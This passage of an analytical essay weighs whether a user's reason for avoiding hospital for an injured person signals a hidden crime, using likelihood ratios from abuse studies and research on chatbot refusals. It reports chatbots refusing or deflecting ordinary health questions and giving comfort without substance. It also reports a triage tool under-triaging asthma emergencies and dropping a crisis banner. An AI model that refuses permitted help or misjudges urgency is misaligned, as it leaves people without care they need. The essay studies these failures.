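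Longer delays seem to be stronger evidence of abuse. In a study of 127 children in Alberta, one of those that Wood and colleagues reviewed, a delay of more than 24 hours was 5.4 times as common among abused children as among the others (a likelihood ratio of 5.4). The published percentages correspond to 6 of 14 abused children and 9 of 113 others. With so few cases, the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.3 to 12.9. Even so, 9 of the 15 children brought in late had not been abused, as far as the doctors could tell.

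A much larger study asked staff to judge whether a delay had been unnecessary. Hoedeman, Puiman and colleagues (2022), in *A validated Screening instrument for Child Abuse and Neglect (SCAN)*, combined records of 24,963 children from eight Dutch emergency departments. When staff thought a family had delayed unnecessarily, the odds of an abuse diagnosis were 3.45 times as high, after adjustment for the child's behaviour, how well the story fitted the injury, and a few other factors. With two more screening questions in the calculation, the figure fell to 2.31. Delay therefore overlaps with other warning signs, and anyone who counts each of them at full strength will overestimate the chance of guilt. (An odds ratio also tends to run higher than the matching likelihood ratio.)

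A likelihood ratio of 3 is a reasonable working figure for a long delay without a good reason. It is probably too high for a short delay, or for one that the family can explain.

### What a ratio of 3 does to a probability

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

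**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

Suppose 1,000 people write to an assistant about a roommate who has hit his head, and 20 of them are hiding a crime against him, an invented base rate of 2%. Suppose also that 60% of the guilty senders and 20% of the innocent ones ask to keep him out of hospital, a likelihood ratio of 3. The assistant then receives 12 such requests from guilty senders and 196 from innocent ones. The chance that any one of these requests comes from a guilty sender is 12 in 208, or about 6%.

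The wish to avoid the hospital triples the odds of guilt from 2:98 to 6:98, but the sender is still very probably innocent.

The same clue leads to a very different result when there is already strong evidence. If a sender has admitted violence, the chance that he is hiding a crime might be 60% before considering that he avoided the hospital. Avoiding it triples the odds from 60:40 to 180:40, which raises the chance to about 82%.

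The table applies a ratio of 3 to the four invented messages. Each starting percentage is an assumed chance that the sender is hiding a crime against the injured person.

| Message | Before counting the avoidance | After counting it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ladder: a fall, and no money for the emergency room | 2% | 6% |
| Pills: an overdose, and fear of immigration officers | 1% | 3% |
| Push: the sender pushed a partner, who "doesn't want to go" | 60% | 82% |
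| Drink: the sender put something in a man's drink | 95% | 98% |

Someone who thinks 2% is too low a starting point for the ladder message can start at 10% instead, and will end at 25%. In the push message, most of the suspicion comes from the admission. Its likelihood ratio is more than 70, enough to raise the probability from 2% to 60%, while the ratio for the avoidance is only 3. In the drink message, the avoidance hardly matters because the sender has already confessed to something worse.

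Base rates matter just as much with real patients. *Diagnostic Tools in the Detection of Physical Child Abuse* describes a test of the Escape checklist on 18,275 children in three emergency departments. The checklist had a likelihood ratio of 40, more than ten times the working figure for avoidance, but the child abuse team confirmed abuse in only 44 of the 420 flagged children. Abuse was so rare among the children screened, about 3 in 1,000, that even a very good test mostly flagged innocent families. The team examined only 89 children, so it may have missed some cases. *Potential Child Abuse Screening in Emergency Department* (Dinpanah and Akbarzadeh Pasha, 2017) reports a similar result from a test of the same checklist in Iran, with 137 suspected victims and 35 confirmed ones among 6,120 children.

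Avoidance also can't reveal much about guilt if innocent people often avoid hospitals too. Even if every guilty person avoided them, the ratio wouldn't be large. In the American survey of people who had survived an overdose, nobody called 911 in 39% of cases. The ratio for not calling would therefore be at most 100 divided by 39, or about 2.6, which assumes that every poisoner refused to call. The limit would be higher for a man who still won't wake, because many of those survivors woke up before anyone needed to call.

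The figures from Metz and colleagues suggest how much the limit can vary. A quarter of families sought care late after a minor accident, so the ratio there can't exceed about 4. After a major accident, only one in twenty did, which allows a ratio of up to about 20. Keeping someone at home is therefore more suspicious when the injury is obviously serious and nothing else explains the choice. The ladder message could describe a roommate who slipped off the bottom rung or one who fell from the roof.

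### Can these figures apply to someone writing to an assistant?

Every child in these studies reached a hospital. The data therefore leave out guilty parents who never took the child in and innocent parents who correctly decided to treat a sprain at home. Including both groups would change the likelihood ratio, but nobody knows in which direction. People who ask an assistant for help treating a child at home are often still deciding whether to go to a hospital, so they may resemble the missing families more than the families in the studies.

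Children also don't decide for themselves whether to see a doctor. If a baby with a broken leg stays home for two days, an adult made that choice. The roommate in the ladder message may have chosen to stay home himself, in which case his choice reveals little about the friend who is typing.

*A comparison of intimate partner and other sexual assault survivors' use* of hospital services looked at women who came to sexual assault centres in Ontario. Among those assaulted by a current or former partner, 49.6% came within 24 hours, compared with 74.8% of those assaulted by a stranger. Coming later was twice as common when the attacker was a partner. But all of these women were victims of a crime, so the study can't show how often people delay after an accident. The women may also have had their own reasons to wait.

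A more basic problem is how researchers decide which children were abused. *Clinical and Radiologic Characteristics Abusive and Nonabusive Head Trauma* (Piteau, 2012) reports that no definitive test for abuse exists. Doctors base their diagnosis partly on the family's story, including any delay. If a late arrival makes doctors suspect abuse, and researchers then count the child as abused because of that suspicion, delay will seem to predict abuse even if it doesn't. Davies and colleagues counted a case as suspected abuse when the hospital notes showed that staff strongly suspected it, whether or not anyone later proved it.

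Another study that Wood and colleagues reviewed shows how much this matters. Of 42 children with broken thigh bones, staff reported 38% to child protection services, but courts confirmed abuse in only 2%. Courts demand a lot of proof, so the true share of abused children was probably between those figures.

Age also distorts the comparison. The median age in the study by Davies and colleagues was about five months in the suspected-abuse group and seven years in the accident group. A seven-year-old who breaks a leg in a playground screams and points to it in front of witnesses, while a baby with a head injury may only seem sleepy. Some of the extra delay in the suspected-abuse group probably occurs because it is harder to notice that a baby is hurt.

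Both of these problems make delay look more incriminating than it is. A ratio of 3 is therefore probably too high for the ladder message, whose sender gives an ordinary, believable reason. Having no insurance also adds little suspicion. The one study in the review that compared uninsured with insured children found no link with abuse. Two others grouped uninsured children with those on Medicaid, and their results suggested more abuse in that group than among privately insured children.

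### Details that reveal more than avoidance

Doctors have much better evidence of abuse than a late arrival at the hospital. *Evaluating Young Children With Fractures for Child Abuse* (Arnold, 2026), which summarises the American Academy of Pediatrics' current guidance, reports that the chance of abuse is as high as 95% when a child under three has a broken rib and there has been no car crash or bone disease. It also reports that about a quarter of fractures in babies under one come from abuse. Raising the probability from a quarter to 95% would take a likelihood ratio of 57. No type of fracture proves abuse by itself, however.

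Earlier injuries are another strong sign of abuse. Berger describes a study in which 27.5% of 200 abused infants had previously had a minor injury, such as a bruise, that someone might have recognized as a warning. None of the 101 infants in the comparison group had. An exact ratio can't be calculated from zero cases, but the true share in that group is unlikely to be above about 3%, so such injuries are probably at least 9 times as common in abused infants.

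| Sign | Likelihood ratio | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No ambulance or helicopter | About 1.5 (derived) | Davies and colleagues |
| Arrival after more than 8 hours | At most about 2 (derived) | Davies and colleagues |
| Arrival after more than 24 hours | 5.4 | Wood and colleagues |
| Suspicious account of the injury | 5.7 to 26.9 | Wood and colleagues |
| Earlier minor injury in an infant | At least about 9 (derived) | Berger |
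| Broken rib, under age three | Up to about 57 (derived) | Arnold |

A story that doesn't fit the injury is probably the most informative sign an assistant will see short of an admission, since it can read an account of what happened but can't take X-rays. In the Dutch study, the odds of an abuse diagnosis were 8 to 10 times as high when the injury didn't match the story. If the sender of the ladder message added that the roommate had finger-shaped bruises around his neck, the fall would no longer explain the injuries. This evidence is circular in the same way as delay, though, because doctors diagnose abuse partly from stories they don't believe.

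In *Estimating the Relevance of Historical Red Flags in the Diagnosis of Abusive Head Trauma*, Hymel, Lee and colleagues (2020) classified 346 young children in intensive care using only medical findings and scans, so the carers' accounts did not affect the classification. A carer's denial that anything had happened to the child had a likelihood ratio of 4.83 for abusive head trauma. Of the children whose carers denied any injury, 81% had definite abusive head trauma. That share was so high because nearly half of all the children in the study had it. With a base rate of 2%, the same denial would raise the chance of abuse to only about 9%.

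Evidence is mixed on whether a changing story suggests abuse. Hymel and colleagues found that fewer than one in ten of the families without definite abuse had changed their story, which makes a change a fairly telling sign. In the Dutch study, knowing that a story was inconsistent added nothing to staff's answers to the other questions. But staff had recorded inconsistency in fewer than 100 cases, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

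An assistant has an advantage in spotting changes to a story because the first version is still in the conversation, but it would need to distinguish a contradiction from an update. A frightened brother who first writes "some pills" and ten minutes later "about twenty paracetamol" has probably found the packet. It is harder to find an innocent explanation when a sender writes that a woman fell downstairs and then that she was never near the stairs. Even then, the sender may have misremembered in a panic, or two relatives may be sharing one phone.

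Another relevant detail is whether the sender answers for an injured person who could answer for herself. In *Compassionate Care*, survivors of sex trafficking described companions who dominated the conversation with hospital staff, filled in the patient's forms and refused to leave the room. The survivors cautioned that no single sign was enough and that such a companion could also seem nice. McCloskey, Williams and colleagues studied similar control in *Abused Women Disclose Partner Interference with Health Care*. Their survey of more than 2,000 women found that physically abused women were more likely to have a partner who obstructed their medical care, according to Wayne State University (2007).

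Abusive control can look like kindness. A woman interviewed for *I Can Remember Thinking, Like Almost Wishing*, a study of women injured by their partners, said her partner would take her car keys or her phone. After most incidents she stayed at home while he was "quote unquote 'taking care of me.'" She saw a doctor after one incident only because she happened to be at work, where colleagues told her to go. Her partner could have sent the push message and sincerely asked, "What should I do for her?"

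Writing on someone else's behalf is too common to count as a clue, but the sender's behavior when the injured person could take part is more informative. If the partner in the push message is awake and talking, an innocent sender can usually pass on a question or hand her the phone. Repeatedly giving reasons not to suggests guilt more strongly than reporting that she dislikes hospitals, although she may simply be asleep or angry.

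A request to hide evidence can be even more revealing, depending on what the sender wants to hide. Fear of a bill or an immigration check explains why someone would stay at home, but not why he would ask how to make a fresh bruise look old, or what his partner should say so that a doctor believes she fell. However, someone who asks how to get rid of drugs before an ambulance arrives may be an innocent friend who fears a possession charge and is about to call for help. No study seems to have measured how often guilty and innocent people make such requests, so any ratio between the two would be a guess.

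An admission is usually the strongest evidence because few people falsely confess to hurting someone. But it mainly shows who caused the injury, not whether it was a crime or who wants the injured person to stay at home. Also, only some guilty people are honest or careless enough to write one.

Weaker details can add up. Suppose the sender of the ladder message, whose chance of guilt is now 6%, contradicts his own story and then refuses to let his conscious roommate answer a question. If each of these details has a likelihood ratio of 5 (another assumption), the chance of guilt rises to about 23% and then to 60%. This calculation works only if the details are independent. "I can't take him in" and "the hospital will ask questions" both express a wish to avoid the hospital, so a reader who multiplies the odds by 3 for each counts the same clue twice.

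### When is suspicion enough to act on?

Missing a case of abuse can be fatal, which is a serious objection to treating avoidance as a weak clue. Relias Media's *Abusive Head Trauma Often Missed in Young Children* describes a study in which doctors missed 31.2% of cases with symptoms at the first visit. Four children died after doctors failed to recognise the abuse at least once. *Recording Risk Factors of Physical Abuse in Children Younger Than 36 Months* (Castagnino, Paglino and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that about a third of abused children suffer further injuries if nobody intervenes, and that 5% to 10% of those children die. When a child could die, even a 6% chance seems too large to ignore.

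The chance of guilt is too large to ignore, but it can justify asking a question even when it is too low to conclude that someone is guilty. Asking requires less evidence because a needless question usually does much less harm than a false accusation. If missing a real case is 50 times as bad as asking one needless question, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of guilt is above about 2%. If wrongly treating someone as guilty is as bad as missing a guilty person, concluding that someone is guilty requires a chance above 50%. These weights are also invented, but under most sensible choices the threshold for asking would still be lower.

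At 6%, the ladder message is well above the first threshold but far below the second. Raising the probability from 2% to 50% would take a likelihood ratio of 49, and no measurement of delay supports a ratio near that. The push message does exceed 50%, but the admission alone puts it at 60%, without counting the avoidance.

Child-protection doctors work in much the same way. Hoedeman and colleagues describe a positive result on their checklist as a reason for a full examination, a complete history and specialist advice, and stress that it is not a diagnosis. *Evaluating Young Children With Fractures for Child Abuse* (Haney, Scherl and colleagues, 2025), the clinical report behind the current American guidance, warns that missing abuse and wrongly diagnosing it both have serious consequences.

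The missed cases don't support treating avoidance as proof either. The children in the Relias Media article had already seen doctors, who often mistook vomiting or irritability for an ordinary illness. Greater suspicion of parents who stay away would not have helped those children, though better questions might have. Castagnino and colleagues examined 417 emergency visits by children under about three with fractures at a hospital in Perugia. Staff had recorded the time between injury and arrival in only 28.8% of cases. In 67 visits the records contained at least one warning sign of abuse, and the hospital referred none of the children to child protection agencies.

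Suzanne Haney, the report's lead author, told the American Academy of Pediatrics that when she evaluates a child for suspected abuse, she often finds an accident or a medical condition instead. She can determine this by examining the child, ordering X-rays and blood tests, and consulting other specialists.

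## What is lost when an assistant treats the request as a sign of guilt?

An assistant that treats the ladder message as a sign of guilt might refuse to answer, or it might reply only "call an ambulance" and ignore the question about care at home. An overcautious assistant might send the same short reply without suspecting anyone. The short reply is much better than a refusal if the sender makes the call, but only about as useful as a refusal if the sender has already decided that the roommate can't afford an ambulance.

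### Danger signs, false beliefs and truthful accounts

The injured person loses the most. If the roommate stays at home, a lot depends on whether his friend notices that he is getting worse. After a blow to the head, the danger signs include repeated vomiting, a worsening headache, a seizure and increasing difficulty waking up. A friend can spot these without training, but one who has never heard of them may let him sleep it off. In the pills message, the brother may seem well enough for his family to relax. A paracetamol overdose can leave someone feeling fairly well for a day while it damages the liver, and the antidote works best within about eight hours of the overdose.

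The man in the drink message already has a danger sign, since he won't wake. He needs an ambulance, and until it comes he should lie on his side so that he doesn't choke if he vomits. He benefits from that advice even if the sender drugged him.

A suspicious reply also leaves false beliefs in place. The sender may think that an emergency department can turn away someone who owes the hospital money, or that patients in Texas have to answer the citizenship question. An assistant could correct either belief in a sentence or two, but not if it treats the belief as an excuse. Other fears are accurate, and an honest reply can't dispel them. For example, a doctor in California has to call the police about a suspected assault.

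A sender who gets no useful answer may leave or come back with a safer-sounding story. The family in the pills message might then ask, "What is the maximum dose of paracetamol for an adult?" The assistant could answer that and never learn that somebody had swallowed twenty tablets. People also change their stories like this for innocent reasons. Some people who use drugs, for example, recommend not mentioning an overdose when calling emergency services, to keep the police away. A sender who is refused learns which details to leave out, and those may be the most medically important ones.

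### Who bears the cost

An assistant that treats a reason for avoiding hospitals as a sign of guilt will mostly suspect people who face barriers to care. People with money, legal status and good past experiences of hospitals seldom need to explain why they are staying away from one. In the Gallup survey of recent AI health users, those in the poorest households were about sixteen times as likely as those in the richest to have turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit. An assistant that treated that reason as suspicious would suspect poor users far more often than rich ones. The survey wasn't about emergencies, where the gap could be smaller.

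People who avoid hospitals for innocent reasons have fewer places to turn after a refusal. An undocumented woman who has stopped going to clinics may have nobody else to ask at midnight, while an insured man can ring his own doctor. For people who tried AI because a health provider had dismissed them, a suspicious reply would repeat that treatment.

Victims of violence lose the same safety information as everyone else. Suppose the partner in the push message writes to the assistant herself: "I hit my head. I can't go to hospital because they'll arrest my boyfriend. What do I do?" She fears the police, wants to keep officials out and is protecting the person who hurt her, so she is helping to conceal a crime. If an assistant withheld safety information from anyone who seemed to be hiding a crime, it would not tell her the danger signs of a head injury.

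The boyfriend may well keep her at home even without a list of danger signs, and she is safer if he knows what a seizure means. A reasonable objection is that the list also helps him, because he could check her against it, find nothing wrong and decide that he can safely keep her at home. The objection is much stronger for a request such as how to make a fresh bruise look old, because refusing that takes nothing away from her care.

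### What people say about being refused

The best evidence on how refusals feel comes from conversations about mental health. In August 2025, *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people in the United States who had used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals there, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

Several users felt that a chatbot had mistaken an ordinary remark for a dangerous one. One man mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, though it hadn't when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and he should see a doctor. Afterwards he wondered what would happen to the information he had shared, because chatbots that respond like this "don't seem to be on your side anymore". A woman who was thinking about how to use a prayer in a ritual was told "I can't break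 curses for you". She hadn't asked it to, and she found the reply insulting.

Another user preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, because with a blunt one you at least know that "something you said is tripping the system". Her point was about clarity, not evading the rules, but someone who knows which words caused a refusal can also leave them out next time.

People's opinions of referrals depended partly on whether they could use them. A man who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right. A disabled woman was wary of the 988 crisis line because a call could bring police to her door for a welfare check. The man who had mentioned his drinking found it patronising to be told to see a doctor, because he had a phone and had already thought of that. The sender of the ladder message named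 the emergency room, so they have presumably thought of it too.

The professionals were more sympathetic to the chatbots and generally supported referrals to human care, because they considered AI too unpredictable in a crisis. But they also wanted chatbots to find out more before refusing. One discussed a chatbot that had refused to tell a user where to find methamphetamine. She understood the refusal, but in her own practice she would have asked what the person was trying to achieve. She suggested that a landlord might have offered to waive the rent in exchange for the drug.

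The survey ratings were much milder than the interviews. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users rated the refusals they read about 3.64 on average, and professionals rated them 4.07. Both groups together rated the long-term effects (4.07) above the short-term ones (3.49). The researchers took the refusals from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly post about bad experiences, so ordinary refusals might have scored higher.

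Only 13 of the users had been refused themselves, and six interviews can't show how often chatbots misread people. Some of the pain came from losing what felt like a friend, which is unlikely to trouble a stranger with a bleeding roommate. A frightened person may even welcome a blunt order. But the misreadings and useless referrals probably do carry over to emergencies, where they would do more harm than they did to the man who was tired after one drink, who could be annoyed for a week without being in danger.

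### Kind replies that ignore the problem

An assistant that doesn't suspect the sender can still fail them by offering comfort instead of an answer. To measure how often this happens, Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, invented 230 requests for advice. Some contained a hard constraint, meaning a fact that makes the obvious answer wrong, such as having missed the cutoff for a benefit. Some expressed distress, some did both and some did neither.

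In one illustration, a frightened person who has just lost a job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. It would be useful to suggest filing for unemployment benefits today, working out monthly spending and checking the options for keeping health insurance. Advice to take time to process the news and reach out to friends would be a poor reply.

The researchers ran 18 models on every request and scored 4,134 replies by hand, without knowing which model wrote each one. They failed a reply if it would be thin or nearly empty without its purely supportive sentences. Two outside raters scored a sample of 191 replies and mostly agreed with the researchers' scores.

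The table gives the share of replies that failed for seven of the models. The last column is closest to the ladder and pills messages, whose senders face a practical barrier and are probably scared.

| Model | Constraint only | Constraint and distress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.3% | 12.3% |
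| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.2% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.5% | 53.8% |

The strongest recent models hardly ever failed, and there is no obvious reason for their successors to be worse. Small models that anyone can download and run cheaply still fail, and an app may use one without saying so. The failure rate also depends on the request. When the sender was distressed, replies failed 3.0% of the time if the request stated its constraint openly, but 19.3% of the time in the scenarios where an empty reply could most easily pass for a good one. The ladder message says outright that the roommate can't pay, so it should be one of the easier cases.

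Training seems to make a large difference. OLMo-2 is an open model whose developers released copies from several stages of its training. On requests with both a constraint and distress, its failure rate was still 52.3% after it had learned from sample answers, and fell to 13.8% after it had also learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. (AI judges did most of the scoring for this part.)

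The low failure rates are limited evidence of how well assistants handle emergencies. A reply that directs the user to appropriate help generally counts as substance, so "go to the emergency room" could pass the test even when the user has just said that he can't afford it. Ariel and Laban also scored whether each reply took account of the constraint, which is closer to what a reply to the ladder message should do, but the failure rates in the table don't include that score. They didn't check whether the advice was medically correct. They tested only the first reply, in English, so the results don't show what happens when a sender writes back, "I told you, he has no insurance."

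### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic trains its Claude assistants partly on *Claude's Constitution*, a public document about how it wants them to behave. In it, Askell and Carlsmith write that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and that too much caution is as real a risk as too much harm. They prefer developing a model's judgement to giving it many fixed rules, and one of their reasons applies to the short ambulance reply. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that covering itself matters more than meeting the person's needs.

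The constitution asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to choose the reply that would work best for all of them. It warns against assuming bad intent on thin evidence. It also says that when a life is at risk, Claude should at least point people to emergency services or give them basic safety information, whatever a business using Claude has instructed. Telling someone only to call an ambulance would meet that minimum, so the case for saying more rests on the rest of the document.

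A user who makes a harmful intention clear can expect more caution, and Claude may stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if the user then claims to have been joking. The sender of the push message is in a slightly different position, since they admit to something already done and ask how to help. Claude could reasonably be wary of that sender and still list the danger signs, because Askell and Carlsmith also want it to give weight to the interests of people other than the user, who here include the partner with the head injury.

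The October 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, includes among its aims both preventing serious harm to users or others and protecting the company from legal and reputational harm (OpenAI, 2025). These aims can conflict in an emergency, because a company worried about lawsuits has a reason to favor "call an ambulance", which is hard to sue over even if the user doesn't follow it.

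On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the aim is for models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes taking account of the foreseeable consequences of what a model does, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. If an assistant ignores the bill in the ladder message, one foreseeable consequence is that the roommate stays at home.

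In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage from the new Spec saying that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The passage is about overruling someone's choices for their own good, and its main example is an angry email. But an assistant makes a similar mistake if it silently decides that a sender wants to hide a crime and answers on that basis, because the sender can't correct a conclusion the assistant never mentions.

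Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the new version is much like the old one. In his view, OpenAI still relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character. The two approaches seem to lead to much the same reply to the ladder message. The push message is a hard case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples don't teach a model how to handle hard cases because their answers are obvious.

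Both documents describe what a company wants, and neither company says it has fully succeeded. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Askell and Carlsmith likewise accept that Claude may fall short of the constitution.

### Two replies to 1,000 senders

The exercise with 1,000 users is easy to try on the ladder message. Suppose that 1,000 people send it, and that 100 of their roommates have an injury that needs hospital treatment tonight. The assistant can't tell which 100. It could send everyone one of these replies:

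- **The short reply** says to take the roommate to hospital or call an ambulance, and nothing else.
- **The fuller reply** gives the same advice. It then explains that the emergency department must treat him whether or not he can pay and that he can apply for charity care afterwards, and it lists the danger signs to watch for if he still won't go.

If 40 of the 100 roommates who need a hospital go to one after the short reply, and the fuller reply persuades a third of the other 60, then 20 more people go.

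The fuller reply could also do harm. Some of the 40 who would have obeyed the short reply might read the list of danger signs, see that the roommate isn't vomiting, and decide to wait. This is false reassurance, because a person can bleed inside the skull for hours before any sign appears. If it kept 20 of those 40 at home, it would cancel the whole gain. The break-even point is therefore 50%. In general:

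**break-even share = share newly persuaded × (number who would stay home ÷ number who would go)**

"Would stay home" and "would go" refer to what people do after the short reply. The table shows how much false reassurance the fuller reply can cause before the short reply becomes the better choice.

| Go to hospital after the short reply | Break-even if the fuller reply persuades a third of the rest | Break-even if it persuades a tenth of the rest |
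| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 of 100 | 50% | 15% |
| 60 of 100 | 22% | 7% |
| 80 of 100 | 8% | 2.5% |

The fuller reply is a safe choice when many people would ignore the short one. But if most people would follow the short one, even a little false reassurance makes the fuller reply worse. This will often be the case when the danger is obvious, as with a man who won't wake, so no part of a reply about him should suggest that waiting is acceptable.

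Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. In the YouGov poll, 91% of the Americans who had decided against an ambulance because of its cost got to a hospital anyway, which is some evidence for the bottom row. But people who ask how to look after someone at home are probably more reluctant to involve a hospital than those Americans were. The assistant can also lower the risk of false reassurance by saying that having no danger signs yet doesn't mean the roommate is safe.

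The calculation leaves out a benefit and a cost of the fuller reply. Some people who stay at home after reading it will recognise a danger sign at 3am and go to hospital then, which the short reply wouldn't have helped them do. It will also persuade some of the 900 roommates who didn't need a hospital to go anyway, and a visit can cost thousands of dollars. That is a serious loss for someone with no savings, but missing a bleed in the brain is worse.

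Guilty senders make little difference to which reply is better. The earlier estimate was that about 6% of people who send the ladder message are hiding a crime, so 6 of the 100 roommates who need a hospital might be victims. If the guilty senders ignore both replies, the fuller reply gets 19 more people to hospital than the short one, instead of 20. If half of the senders were guilty, it would still get 10 more there. Suspicion alone therefore doesn't make the short reply better. The short reply would be better only if the fuller one made guilty senders behave worse, for example by reassuring an attacker who would otherwise have panicked and called an ambulance. Some attackers probably would panic, but there would have to be a lot of them to outweigh the innocent senders whom the fuller reply persuades.

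### Fear that the assistant will tell the police

Some senders may worry that the conversation will reach the police. In August 2025, OpenAI said its reviewers might refer a conversation to the police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to other people, but that it wasn't referring cases of self-harm. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, the company acknowledged it had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 without telling the police. It then said it would change its referral criteria.

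The August 2025 policy was about people planning to hurt others, so it would be a stretch to apply it to the ladder or pills message. The drink message is closer, since a man may be dying because of what the sender did. A referral could save him, but only if somebody reviews the conversation within minutes and the company can tell the police where he is. If the sender called an ambulance, it would almost certainly reach him sooner.

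The evidence that fear of a referral stops people from telling an assistant the truth is only indirect. The man who had mentioned his drinking began to worry about privacy after a single refusal, though nobody had threatened to report him. The woman who was wary of the crisis line specifically feared a police visit. One therapist Tang and colleagues interviewed tells every patient at the outset that she has a legal duty to act if she thinks a patient may die by suicide. Her patients can then decide what to say. Someone typing to an assistant in a panic is unlikely to have read the company's policy and may assume the company reports far more than it does.

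Assuming guilt could endanger the injured person. The friend who shared his pills might leave them out and write only that someone "won't wake up". The assistant should still tell him to call an ambulance, but it would have no reason to mention naloxone, which could keep his friend breathing until the ambulance arrives. Clear limits on police involvement might help, as they seem to have done with overdose calls in British Columbia.

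## When does accepting an innocent explanation endanger the injured person?

An assistant could correctly believe the sender of the ladder message and still give advice that leads to the roommate's death. The roommate's lack of insurance explains why he wants to stay at home, but it has no bearing on whether he is bleeding inside his skull. A sympathetic reader can easily go from accepting that someone has a good reason to avoid the hospital to assuming that they probably don't need to go.

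### Poisonings that people safely manage at home

Home is often the right place for someone who has swallowed something harmful. The best evidence comes from American poison centres, which give free, confidential advice by phone at any hour. Their national association, America's Poison Centers (2026), counted 2,092,689 cases of possible poisoning in 2024. Metz, Marsolais and colleagues (2026) report in *Poisoning Prevention, Treatment, and Detection as Public Health Investments* that nearly 1.4 million people in 2023, or 66% of cases, did not need to go to a health facility. Using nine surveys of callers, they estimate that about 45% of these people would otherwise have gone to an emergency department, or more than 600,000 avoided visits that year. The surveys' figures ranged from 22% to 70%, and the association paid for the study, so the estimate is rough and possibly too high.

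The share is even higher for poisonings at home, where 93% of patients safely stayed with the help of the Minnesota Regional Poison Center, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. But a third of all the centre's patients were under six, and many of them had probably swallowed very little. Just under a quarter of cases were intentional, and the centre attributes the more serious outcomes among teenagers and adults to these cases. If the brother in the pills message took the tablets on purpose, he belongs to that riskier group.

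The 93% also depends on the specialists, who could send a caller to hospital if the answers worried them, so it doesn't show that staying home is safe for a family that decides on its own.

### Three conditions that can seem mild and get worse

**Paracetamol overdose.** The liver turns most of a normal dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) into harmless substances and a small part into a toxin, which it neutralises with glutathione. After an overdose, the toxin uses up the glutathione and liver cells start to die. Pain under the right ribs tends to come only on the second or third day, and the liver can fail soon after. The antidote, acetylcysteine, replenishes the glutathione, so it works best early. Doctors decide who needs it mainly from a blood test taken at least four hours after a single overdose, and watching the brother cannot replace that test.

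A blow to the head can tear an artery just inside the skull. The person may pass out, wake up and talk normally for hours while blood collects. At first the blood displaces some of the fluid around the brain, so the pressure hardly rises. Once no more fluid can be displaced, the pressure climbs steeply, and someone who was chatting can become unconscious very quickly. A torn vein bleeds more slowly, and symptoms can take days or weeks to appear, particularly in older people. Most people who hit their heads have no bleeding inside the skull, so many families can truthfully say that the last bump did no harm.

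**Opioid overdose after naloxone.** Naloxone pushes opioids off the brain receptors through which they slow breathing, and keeps them off for roughly 30 to 90 minutes. It doesn't remove them from the body, so any opioid still in the blood can then return to the receptors. Methadone can last for more than a day. A man who is awake at ten o'clock may therefore stop breathing at eleven, while his friends think he is sleeping off the drug. The recoveries in Pittsburgh suggest that this is far from inevitable.

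With any of these conditions, "he seems fine" can be perfectly true when the sender types it.

### The ChatGPT Health test

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues report the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health, which used 60 cases and 16 conditions. They made the cases by writing 30 scenarios both with and without findings such as blood tests. Three doctors decided how urgently each case needed care.

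Each of the 960 replies had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Half of the cases had a single correct answer:

| Correct advice | Cases | Replies that were correct | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% | 64.8% too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 7.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% | 51.6% not urgent enough |

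The last row is the source of the widely quoted finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it advised less urgent care than they needed. That was 33 of 64 replies about two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Of those 33 replies, 28 were about asthma. In a separate check on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery, none of ChatGPT Health's 128 replies under-triaged the emergency.

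The asthma failures are still worrying because of the reasoning behind them. ChatGPT Health identified a sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, then discounted it, partly because he was "still speaking in full sentences". The roommate's friend might say the same about him. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the system performs poorly when the danger comes from how an illness will progress. Head injuries and paracetamol overdoses are dangerous for the same reason, though neither was among the clear emergencies they tested.

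Reassuring details also seemed to interfere with a safety feature for suicidal users, a banner linking to the 988 crisis line. One invented patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 replies when he gave only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 replies when he added normal test results, which have no bearing on whether he will take the pills.

### "It's not that bad, and we can't go"

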